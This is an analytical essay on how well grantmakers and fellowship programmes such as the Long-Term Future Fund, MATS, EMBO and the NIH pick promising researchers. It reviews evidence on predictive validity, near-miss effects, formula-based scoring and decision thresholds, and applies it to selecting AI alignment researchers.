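*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the most detailed public review of early grants in the field. It covers two rounds, from November 2018 and April 2019, so recipients had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and briefly searched Google and two online forums for the results of the other 23.

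| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Counting the five excluded grants as failures would lower the rate to 39% of grants and 33% of the money, which may be where his figure comes from. If we count only the 23 grants and ignore the six with little information, the rate is 65%. That is probably too high, but counting all six as failures would be too harsh, because Sempere followed up some of the obscure grants and found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

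These categories measure success against expectations, so they are hard to use for judging the fund. Sempere found the result a little disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Others could reasonably conclude that it was taking too little. The top category would also count a pleasant surprise the same as the founding of a major research institute, although the institute might be worth more than all the other grants together.

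Not all the grants were for research. Of the two that Sempere describes in detail, one gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, and the other supported a community centre in Moscow. Miles's average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated his grant more successful than expected, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher. Neither outcome is much help in judging how well the fund recognises research taste.

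People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. This supports relying on past work, but it comes from one person's quick judgments, and people with a track record also tend to be more visible online, so their successes are easier to find. Sempere also notes that a funder who relies on past work asks people to prove themselves unpaid first, which not everyone can afford.

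Sempere gave some of the fund's managers a grant-by-grant version but kept it private, partly because a mistaken negative review could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk. His concern is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the ratings. The fund went on to make more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, so the 23 he reviewed are less than 3% of the total number. EA Funds calls the fund highly impactful but gives no outcome data. It promises that the fund's successor will publish regular reports with impact assessments.

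Staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, often record the probability that a grant will reach some milestone and later check whether it did (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). By March 2022, they had recorded 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them. Open Philanthropy found that its staff were well calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. They were less good at telling future successes from failures. If an investigator gave every grant a 60% chance and 60% succeeded, the predictions would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between two applicants.

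These predictions cover much more than alignment, and reaching a milestone is different from choosing a good problem. Staff hadn't yet marked another 602 predictions true or false, though they were ready to score. Staff often score an overdue prediction when the grant comes up for renewal, so the scored set may contain too few predictions about grants that nobody wanted to renew.

Coefficient Giving also surveyed a few hundred people in 2020 and 2023 about what had influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* explains that one purpose was to evaluate its grants. But the surveys covered people already working on catastrophic risks or fairly likely to do so, so they probably missed grantees who achieved little and left the field.

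### The missing careers of rejected applicants

MATS also surveyed former fellows from its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) responded. MATS reports that 78% of respondents were working on alignment and 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as posts on LessWrong. The share of all fellows from those programmes working on alignment could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what the non-respondents were doing.

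No comparable figures seem to exist for people MATS turned down. Suppose 25 of 125 fellows later do outstanding research, compared with 20 of 2,000 rejected applicants. The programme would have missed 20 of the 45 outstanding researchers who applied, even though it would look excellent at spotting talent because its fellows were 20 times as likely to succeed.

A simple comparison between fellows and rejected applicants would also fail to separate good selection from the benefits of attending. In a later survey of 123 former fellows, respondents most often credited MATS with giving them connections and a stronger CV. Either could help someone get a job even if their judgment was no better than a rejected applicant's.

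MATS could avoid this problem by comparing rejected applicants with one another. It could search for the later work of 500 people it turned down for its seventh and eighth cohorts, which would take about two weeks at ten minutes per person. Since none of them attended those cohorts, a link between their application scores and their later work couldn't be due to the programme. Some will have got into a later MATS cohort or another fellowship, so MATS would need to analyse them separately.

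## Whether early ratings of scientists predict later achievement

The alignment field is too young to show whether the people its assessors rate highly go on to do important work. Funders in medicine and the social sciences have been rating young scientists for decades, and some kept records of the people they turned down.

Even with such records, it is hard to tell whether a committee chose well. Winners receive money, time and a line on their CV, so they might outperform rejected applicants even if the committee had chosen at random. Few funders track rejected applicants, many of whom change field or stop applying. Most studies also use crude measures of achievement, such as papers and citations. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015), in *Early career grants, performance, and careers*, noted that researchers had hardly investigated whether the winners of career grants perform as well as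 funders expect.

### Fellows and the people they beat

The Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, a German foundation for biomedical research, chooses fellows using an outside reviewer, an interview and a board of seven scientists. Bornmann and Daniel (2005), in *Selection of research fellowship recipients by committee peer review*, analysed 2,697 applications from 1985 to 2000. They concluded that the procedure was highly valid, because other scientists cited the fellows' articles considerably more often than the average article in the same fields. But the rejected applicants' articles may also have been cited more than average. A foundation that attracts ambitious students from good laboratories could choose among them at random and still end up with fellows whose work is cited more than average.

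A later study of the foundation, *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin, 2008), did compare successful and unsuccessful applicants for postdoctoral fellowships. The successful applicants had an average h-index of 3.84, compared with 2.72 for the others. (A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each.) The study covered papers that applicants had published before they applied, so it shows that the board recognised good past work, which is easier than predicting future work.

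Bornmann and colleagues' own study is a better test, because it also counts what people published after the decision. It covers two programmes of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), one for postdoctoral researchers and one for scientists who have recently set up their first laboratory. In both, an expert interviewed each applicant and committee members gave scores from 1 to 10. The study followed applicants for about five to seven years.

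| | Postdoctoral researchers | New group leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 130 of 668 | 39 of 297 |
| Later papers, approved compared with rejected | +31% | +31% |
| Citations per later paper, approved compared with rejected | +22% | +49% |
| Approved applicants who did no better than the median rejected one | 37% | 26% |
| Rejected applicants who did at least as well as the median approved one | 48% | 32% |

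The last two rows use the h-index. If EMBO had chosen at random, both figures would have been about 50% or slightly higher. The committees therefore did better than chance, though not by much for postdoctoral researchers. By a rough calculation, their decisions correspond to an AUC of about 0.6 for postdoctoral researchers and nearly 0.7 for group leaders.

Bornmann and colleagues think the group leaders were easier to judge because they had longer publication records. That is plausible, but the count of the group leaders' later papers starts in the year they applied, so it includes some work they had finished before the committee met. Bornmann and colleagues also acknowledge that the winners may have published more because they had EMBO's support.

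In one German programme, the winners and losers differed very little. Its strict entry requirements and 52% acceptance rate left the committee few chances to tell strong applicants from weak ones. However, 91% of published studies that include unfunded applicants report at least some predictive validity, although many of the effects are small and studies that found nothing may be less likely to get published.

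### Ranking the strongest applicants

Assessors often have several strong applicants for each place, so they usually need to do more than screen out weak ones. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (2009) compared the Dutch social science research council's decisions with applicants' past publications and citations. The council could distinguish applicants with above-average records from those with below-average ones. Among applicants with above-average records, however, a better record was not associated with a better chance of a grant, and the best rejected applicants had significantly stronger records than the winners.

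*A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals*, by Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, also examined three years of later work by applicants in psychology and economics. In psychology, the council funded 119 of 370 applications. The study selected an equal number of "best rejected" applicants, those whose earlier papers had the highest citation rates.

| Psychology applicants | Average h-index before the decision | Average h-index after |
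|---|---|---|
| Funded | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All rejected | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Best rejected | 4.1 | 3.5 |

This comparison is unfair to the council because the study selected the rejected applicants with the most past citations. If the council had chosen the winners by lottery, they would have had average records, while the 119 most cited of the 251 rejected applicants would have been about 0.84 standard deviations above average in past citations. If past and later citations had a correlation of 0.5, the rejected group would also have been 0.42 standard deviations ahead afterwards. A committee with some skill would narrow this gap but might not close it.

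The table suggests that the council could have funded slightly more productive people by looking only at past citations. But most of the differences after the decision weren't statistically significant, and choosing people by citations would favour popular topics and older applicants. In the EMBO programmes, the winners published more than the best rejected applicants, but those applicants' papers usually had more citations.

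### The dispute over NIH scores

The largest body of evidence about ranking comes from the NIH, the US government's medical research funder. Its review committees give each application a percentile score, and a score of 5 means the application ranked in roughly the top 5% of those the committee reviewed that year. Many applicants already run a laboratory, and reviewers judge the project as well as the person, so these scores are only indirect evidence about early-career selection.

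An analysis of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008 found that those with better scores tended to produce better results. Because all of the projects were funded, the differences couldn't come from some getting money and others being turned down. The table shows how much less a grant produced, on average, if its score was one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse.

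| Grants compared | Fewer papers | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Same field and year | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Same field, year and publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also the same experience, past grants, institution and demographics | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Controlling for investigators' past publications reduced the difference in citations only from 19.6% to 15.2%. So most of the useful information in the scores was not in the publication record, and the experts seem to have gained some of it by reading the applications.

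In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. They found that scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. The scores predicted which grants would have above-median citations barely better than guessing (AUC 0.54). Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations, though some investigators may have forgotten to acknowledge the grant in their papers.

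These two findings are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' figures, each additional percentile point goes with 9.6 fewer citations. Two grants ten points apart therefore differ by 96 citations on average, about a third of the 291 that the average grant receives. But citations to individual grants have a standard deviation of about 600, so the score is almost useless for predicting how any one grant will turn out.

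Such a score is more useful to a funder that makes many decisions than to one that makes few. If the NIH could afford only half of these 102,740 grants, choosing by score would produce roughly 8% to 16% more citations per grant than a lottery. The lower figure adjusts for differences in field, year and applicants' backgrounds. If a laboratory were choosing between two people from a similarly strong group, the one with the better score would do better only about 53% of the time.

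Fang and colleagues go too far when they describe most applications with scores between 3 and 20 as indistinguishable. They based this partly on comparisons between neighbouring scores, such as 10 and 11. With about 5,000 grants at each score, the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations. These comparisons would usually fail to detect a real difference of 10 citations, even though such differences add up over a wider range of scores.

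In both analyses, the very best scores predicted later results. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better led to significantly more citations, and the larger analysis found the strongest link between scores and results near the top. This is a little surprising, since the two NeurIPS committees barely agreed about which papers were the best. NIH committees may find it easier to recognise an exceptional application because they discuss it as a group, or exceptional applications may come from people whose next few papers are already nearly finished.

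The NIH sometimes funds an application with a poor score, for example after an appeal. About 1% of the grants in the larger analysis had scores worse than 50, and they did better than their scores predicted. Staff apparently had good reasons for many of these exceptions, which supports giving an investigator some room to overrule a panel. But the exceptions were rare, and there is no reason to expect the same results if staff overruled reviewers routinely.

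### What winning does to a career

A funder's winners often go on to win more grants and better jobs. This may be because the funder chose well, because winning helped them, or both. To find out how much winning helped, researchers compare people who barely won with people who barely lost. If a funder has money for 20 people, the 20th and 21st on its list are probably about equally good, so a large difference between such people later on is more likely to come from the grant than from ability.

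Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used this method in *The Matthew effect in science funding* to study a Dutch programme that awards grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs. The Matthew effect is sociologists' name for early success making later success more likely. The programme funded applicants strictly in order of their scores. The table compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

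| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. But publications, citations and h-index did not jump at the funding cutoff. So winning seems to have improved people's careers without making their research measurably better.

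The narrow losers won fewer mid-career grants partly because fewer of them applied. Among those who did apply, 44% of the narrow winners and 25% of the narrow losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same success rate as before, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. By this kind of calculation, their lower application rate accounts for between a third and a half of the gap. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost almost nothing.

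Higher-ranked applicants had more publications and citations after the competition, so the committees' rankings contained some information. But the rankings were related to applicants' earlier publications and citations in much the same way, so a simple count of past work might have predicted the later work about as well.

Studies of hiring have a similar problem. When Bai and colleagues tested economists' references, they counted a job at a top-ten department as success, but another committee decides who gets such a job. To show that the referees had recognised good researchers, a study would need to assess the research itself, preferably using readers who didn't know where the authors worked.

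#### A larger test in six funders

The Dutch advantage may be unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Of the applicants who won early-career grants, 26% later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who lost. Among applicants near the funding line, the rates were 20% and 18%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So most of the overall gap seems to come from differences between the applicants, although the study's statistical model still showed some benefit from winning.

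That benefit came mainly from winners applying more often. The model estimates that 36% of winners and 29% of equally good losers would apply again within five years of a first application. Reviewers didn't seem to give earlier winners higher scores. The study had no data on applications to other funders, which losers may be particularly likely to make.

Grants also had little effect on research output in two other studies. *Getting off to a flying start?* compares applicants who narrowly won or missed Dutch grants for working abroad, and reports no significant difference in publications or citations over the next five years, or in how many people stopped publishing. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that British winners later attracted more research income than those who didn't win, but otherwise had similar academic output. Women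 who won, however, improved their citations and their influence in their field more than women who didn't.

If money does little to raise citations, it probably explains little of the difference between EMBO's winners and losers, and the committees' judgment explains more. This inference is tentative because near-miss studies measure a grant's effect only on people close to the funding cutoff. A grant might help someone far above the cutoff more, or matter more in a field where experiments are expensive.

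### Whether an early setback helps

The well-known study *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) appears to show that narrowly missing a grant can be good for a scientist. For the years 1990 to 2005, it compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant, worth $1.3 million on average, with 623 who narrowly missed one.

Over the next ten years, the winners and losers who stayed in the NIH system published about the same number of papers. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. The losers' share was also higher in the next five years.

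These figures leave out people who never applied for or received another NIH grant. Wang and colleagues estimate that narrowly missing a grant raised the chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. Some of these people probably left science, while others may have moved abroad, joined companies or found funding elsewhere. If the weaker near-miss applicants were the ones who left, those who remained would look better as a group even if nobody had improved.

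Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the least successful winners until the same share of each group remained. The losers were still ahead, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the setback had probably improved the people who persevered. They also found no difference in earlier records between the winners and losers who stayed.

But the removal test can fail if the winners and losers leave for different reasons. Suppose each group has 50 strong scientists, who get hits with 20% of their papers, and 50 weaker ones, who get hits with 10%. They all publish equally often. Among the winners, five strong and five weaker scientists leave for family reasons. Among the losers, 20 weaker scientists leave because they are discouraged.

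| Group | Strong | Weaker | Papers that are hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners who stay | 45 | 45 | 15.0% |
| Winners after removing ten weaker ones | 45 | 35 | 15.6% |
| Losers who stay | 50 | 30 | 16.3% |

The losers come out ahead even after the removal, although no individual became a better scientist. The six-funder study raises this objection and offers some evidence for it. Among applicants near the funding line who applied again five years later, the losers had higher citation rates between the two applications. The difference disappeared when the study counted everyone near the line, including people who never applied again. With a ten-year gap between applications, the losers had no advantage at any of the funders. One of the paper's reviewers says the five-year result seems to come mainly from the Austrian funder.

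The NIH was not among the six funders, so a near miss may still have helped some American scientists. But an assessor shouldn't treat a past rejection as a sign of strength in itself. Continuing to work on a good idea after a rejection is some evidence of conviction, and the assessor can look at what the candidate did with the idea.

### What carries over to alignment

Experts can identify a group of promising people but are poor at ranking the people within it. Of the findings here, this is the most likely to hold in alignment, because it appears in different countries and fields and none of the likely explanations is specific to medicine or social science. The exact figures are less likely to apply. EMBO's committees chose among people who had all published research, and they still made many mistakes with postdoctoral researchers. Alignment programmes often choose people with less experience,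 so their ratings may well be less accurate.

Alignment's standards also change quickly. Suppose a rating correlates at 0.4 with the quality of someone's work by current standards, and quality by current standards correlates at 0.6 with quality by the standards of five years later. Unless the assessor foresaw the change, the rating will correlate at only about 0.24 with quality by the later standards. For example, if an assessor hires Ruth to study small models and researchers later decide that only large models matter, her work will gather few citations, though her choice may have been sensible when she made it.

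Research taste includes foreseeing which problems will matter, and the older studies barely test for this. A molecular biologist can have a successful career working on problems that everyone already considers important. Alignment may have a greater need for people who notice important problems early, and paper and citation counts don't show who noticed a problem first.

Accumulating advantage is a bigger problem in a small field. If employers trust MATS's selection, the jobs that its former fellows get aren't independent evidence that MATS chose well. Ratings of former fellows' later work by researchers who can't see the names or affiliations would be more informative, although people in a small field would recognise some of it.

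Programmes can also do more for applicants who narrowly miss a place. Studies differ on how much a near miss harms a career, but most find that unsuccessful applicants are less likely to apply again. A short message telling applicants that they were close, and when to reapply, might keep a good researcher in the field. Programmes should be honest about the odds, since competition could easily be stronger the next year.

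MATS could run its own near-miss study by comparing the people on its summer 2026 waiting list who never got a place with the fellows whom the same streams had ranked just above them. With 60 people in each group, the difference in the share doing good research three years later would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Combining four cohorts of that size would reduce the margin to about nine points, which is small enough to detect a large effect of the fellowship but not a modest one.

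## Combining the evidence and making the decision

At the end of a hiring round, an assessor might have Clara's work-test score, two references, an account of how she chose her last project, and interview notes. Each is weak evidence by itself, and they may conflict. The assessor can read everything and form an overall impression, or score each piece of evidence and combine the scores using a formula with the same weights for every candidate.

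### Formula or impression

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared experts' predictions with a formula's in 25 samples of employees and students. The experts generally had at least as much information as the formula, and often more. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with later outcomes. The stricter estimate is for a formula whose weights were set using one group of people and then applied to another.

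| Outcome | Formula | Formula, stricter estimate | Experts' impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula would put the better candidate first in about 64% of pairs, and the experts would in 59%. This difference is small for one decision but useful over a hundred.

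Experts mostly lose accuracy by being inconsistent. They may give a lot of weight to publications for one candidate and to the interview for the next, without a good reason. If they know nothing useful beyond what is in the formula, then:

accuracy of impression = accuracy of best formula × match × consistency

Here match is how closely the expert's usual weights resemble the best ones, and consistency is how steadily the expert applies them. If both are 0.8, the formula's 0.44 falls to 0.28, which is the figure for experts predicting job performance. An expert who wrote down their usual weights and stuck to them would reach 0.35. Kuncel and colleagues report that models built from an expert's usual weights consistently beat the expert, and that experts' extra insights usually add little or nothing.

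Few of the samples resemble research hiring. In one, an admissions committee's ratings of 23 graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with later achievement, compared with 0.40 for a formula based on test scores, grades and the quality of the student's university. In another, academics' ratings of 38 graduate students had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the formula. Both samples are tiny, and the second is the only one of the 25 in which the experts' ratings had a higher correlation than the formula.

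A formula also can't use anything that nobody has scored. If the assessor doesn't rate how well Clara chooses problems, her taste won't affect the total. Kuncel and colleagues recommend that experts spend their time collecting evidence and let a formula combine it. For research taste, that means a person reads the work and rates the researcher's choices, and the formula adds up the ratings.

### When to overrule the formula

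In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired for routine service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. A test labelled each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires tended to leave, and there was no sign that these hires were more productive while they stayed.

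Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicants turned the job down. The test also came from the records of many people doing nearly the same job, and no alignment organisation seems to have a formula based on similar evidence. An alignment assessor therefore has more reason to make exceptions than those managers did, but feeling sure that a candidate is a special case isn't enough to justify one.

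Allowing some exceptions may also be necessary to get assessors to use a formula at all. *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie* (Neumann, Niessen and Meijer, 2025) reports that people use formulas more when they keep some control over the decision, and that the results are often still more accurate than overall impressions.

A sensible compromise is to start from the formula's score, allow small adjustments and require a written reason for each. The reason should be a fact that the formula doesn't already include. For example, Clara might fall just short because she has only one paper, but dated messages show that she proposed the test that exposed the paper's main flaw. "She was impressive in the interview" is a poor reason if the formula already includes an interview score.

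### The MATS composite score

For summer 2026, MATS scored its empirical applicants with a formula:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Suppose Dev scores 3 for research skills, 2 for technical execution and 4 for soft skills. His composite is 1.5 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.8, compared with an average of 2.46 among applicants who reached mentors. If his research had been in a distant field, MATS would have counted only 60% of his research skills score, and his composite would have been 2.2.

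The composite score's AUC falls from 0.82 across the whole empirical pool to 0.68 among applicants who reached mentors, mostly because MATS used the score to choose those applicants. The table shows the size of this effect using figures from MATS, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Composite score | Reached mentors | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, among those who reached mentors |
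|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Third | 31% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth | 58% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

Applicants in the top fifth were about 30 times as likely to be ranked as those in the bottom fifth, but only about five times as likely among applicants who reached a mentor.

The composite was better at ruling out weak candidates than at ordering strong ones. Among applicants with a percentile score at the mentor stage, streams ranked 14% of those in the bottom four deciles, 24% in the next four and 37% in the top two. But MATS found little difference between the top decile (38%) and the one below it (35%). These figures describe mentors' choices, not applicants' later performance.

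The exact weights mattered very little. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* reports an AUC of 0.674 for the official weights, which MATS chose by judgment, and 0.675 for equal weights on the five underlying qualities. Weights fitted to the mentors' choices reached 0.71, but MATS seems to have fitted and tested them on the same 480 applicants, so the real gain is probably smaller. A small organisation without data can therefore start with equal weights.

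Adding more signals didn't help much either. Besides the small gains from the research-taste and coding tests, MATS found that the risk-ranking question raised the AUC by 0.03, years of involvement in AI safety raised it by about 0.01, and the number of AI safety activities added nothing. The margin of error for each of these gains included zero.

Small gains are normal even when a new signal is useful. If two unrelated signals have correlations of *r*₁ and *r*₂ with performance, the best combination of them has a correlation of:

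√(*r*₁² + *r*₂²)

Adding a signal with a correlation of 0.20 to one with a correlation of 0.40 raises the combined correlation to only 0.45, and the gain is usually smaller if the signals overlap.

MATS also tried counting how many of five signals put an applicant above the median. According to MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?*, this count had an AUC of 0.680, almost the same as the composite's 0.678. Streams ranked 9% of applicants who were above the median on no signals and 67% of those who were above it on all five. However, only 24 people were above the median on all five, and anyone who hadn't taken the taste test could reach four at most.

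MATS made an exception to its formula for 14 applicants, sending them to mentors because their coding scores were in the top tenth. Streams ranked five of them (36%). MATS concludes that this route clearly added value, because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced normally. That comparison is unfair, since the lowest scorers had an average composite of 0.06, while the exceptions averaged 2.55. A better baseline is the 19% of all empirical applicants reaching mentors whom streams ranked. With only 14 exceptions, the difference could easily be chance.

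### What a test can do when strong candidates are rare

Suppose 10 of 100 applicants are strong, and a test passes 70% of the strong ones and 20% of the rest. Seven strong applicants and 18 others pass, so only 28% of those who pass are strong. That is much better than the 10% expected from choosing at random, but most of those who pass are still weaker applicants because so many more of them applied.

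A second test of the same quality helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The table shows the average results if everyone takes both.

| Result | Applicants | Strong applicants | Chance that each is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 8.5 | 4.9 | 58% |
| Pass one | 33.0 | 4.2 | 13% |
| Fail both | 58.5 | 0.9 | 1.5% |

Requiring candidates to pass both tests raises the share of strong candidates among those who pass from 28% to 58%, but it also rejects half of the strong candidates. The improvement would be smaller if the tests tended to be wrong about the same candidates, as references are when one referee repeats another's opinion.

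Attracting better applicants can help as much as adding a test. If 30 of the 100 applicants were strong, 60% of those who passed the first test would be strong, and the assessor would find 21 strong applicants instead of five.

### Where to set the bar

The right cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a good choice brings a benefit *B* and a bad one costs *C*, the assessor should accept a candidate when the chance of success is above:

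*C* / (*B* + *C*)

An employer with few supervisors has a high *C*, which is why the hiring managers MATS interviewed felt they couldn't risk mistakes. If a bad hire does twice as much harm as a good hire does good, the threshold is 67%, and candidates who passed both tests still fall below it. Passing a third independent test would raise their chance of being strong to 83%. Only about a third of the strong applicants would pass all three, but that may not matter to an employer with one vacancy.

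For a funder of small grants, suppose instead that a successful project is worth ten times its grant and a failed one is worth nothing. A success gains nine grants and a failure loses one, so the threshold for funding is a 10% chance of success. This funder should support everyone who passes at least one test. Almost four in five of its grants will fail, but the gain is worth about 50 grants, compared with 41 if it funds only people who pass both. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* similarly argues that a grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as valuable as one certain to prevent 500.

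The funder can follow this rule only if it has enough money for 41 or 42 grants. If it has money for eight, it should choose from the people who passed both tests. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar in this way. It required an average score of 2.0 from its managers before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023, when applications were unusually good and donations unusually low.

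Linch Zhang, one of the managers, described a common borderline case where a recent graduate of a leading university proposes independent research that the managers don't find compelling. He thought the typical application of this kind would have been just above the 2.0 bar and a bit below the 2.5 bar. The same person could therefore have won a grant in early 2022 and been rejected a year later, even if neither their judgment nor the fund's opinion of it had changed.

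Employers can lower the threshold by limiting the harm a bad hire can do. If a short paid trial reduces that harm to half the value of a good hire, the threshold falls from 67% to 33%, and everyone who passed both tests is worth trying. Funders should set a higher threshold for projects that could do harm beyond wasting the money. If more people meet the threshold than there are places, and the evidence can't separate them, the assessor can draw lots.

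### Keeping a record

These thresholds help only if an assessor who says "60%" is right about 60% of the time, and the assessor can't check that from memory. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts who select for rare and complex jobs make specific predictions that someone can verify. Here is a possible record for Clara's grant:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Fund for one year, 11 January 2027 |
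| Score | 2.4, just below the usual cut-off of 2.5 |
| Reason for the exception | Messages show that she proposed the short-story test |
| Prediction | Two outside researchers will each rate her choice of experiments as "very good" |
| Confidence | 60% |
| Main doubt | She may spend too long on repairs |
| Review date | 1 February 2028 |

Open Philanthropy's form for recording predictions has entries for the prediction, confidence, date and result. One example gives a 75% chance that, after two years, a trusted expert will think a grantee's work is very good. Predictions like this are better for assessing research taste than most milestones.

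Open Philanthropy's forecasting also had weaknesses that others could avoid. Prieto reports that staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes, and that their Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Events they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and might have scored them too generously. A colleague who hasn't seen the stated confidence would be a better judge.

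The result also has to be available on the review date. In *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), the charity evaluator GiveWell reviews 198 resolved forecasts by its researchers. They had sometimes predicted the result of an analysis that they hadn't done by the deadline, often because the grant was running late. For Clara's grant, the assessor should therefore reserve an hour of the two outside researchers' time in advance.

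It takes a while to learn much from such a record. With 30 predictions at 70% confidence, chance alone could easily put the share that comes true 16 percentage points above or below 70%. Assessors at the same organisation can pool their records to find shared errors sooner. They should also analyse exceptions separately, to find out whether the people they admitted despite the formula did better than those who barely passed it.

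The record should include some of the people the assessor turned down, with a prediction for each. An assessor could choose ten rejected candidates at random and the ten closest to the cut-off, then look up their work two years later. At ten minutes each, this would take a little over three hours. The random group represents all the rejections, but it may miss mistakes if they are rare. In the earlier example, the first test rejected 75 people, of whom three were strong, so a random ten would include a strong one only about 35% of the time. If the score is any good, mistakes should be more common near the cut-off. If the assessor finds no public work by a candidate, the result is unknown rather than a failure, because the candidate may have joined a company that doesn't publish its research.
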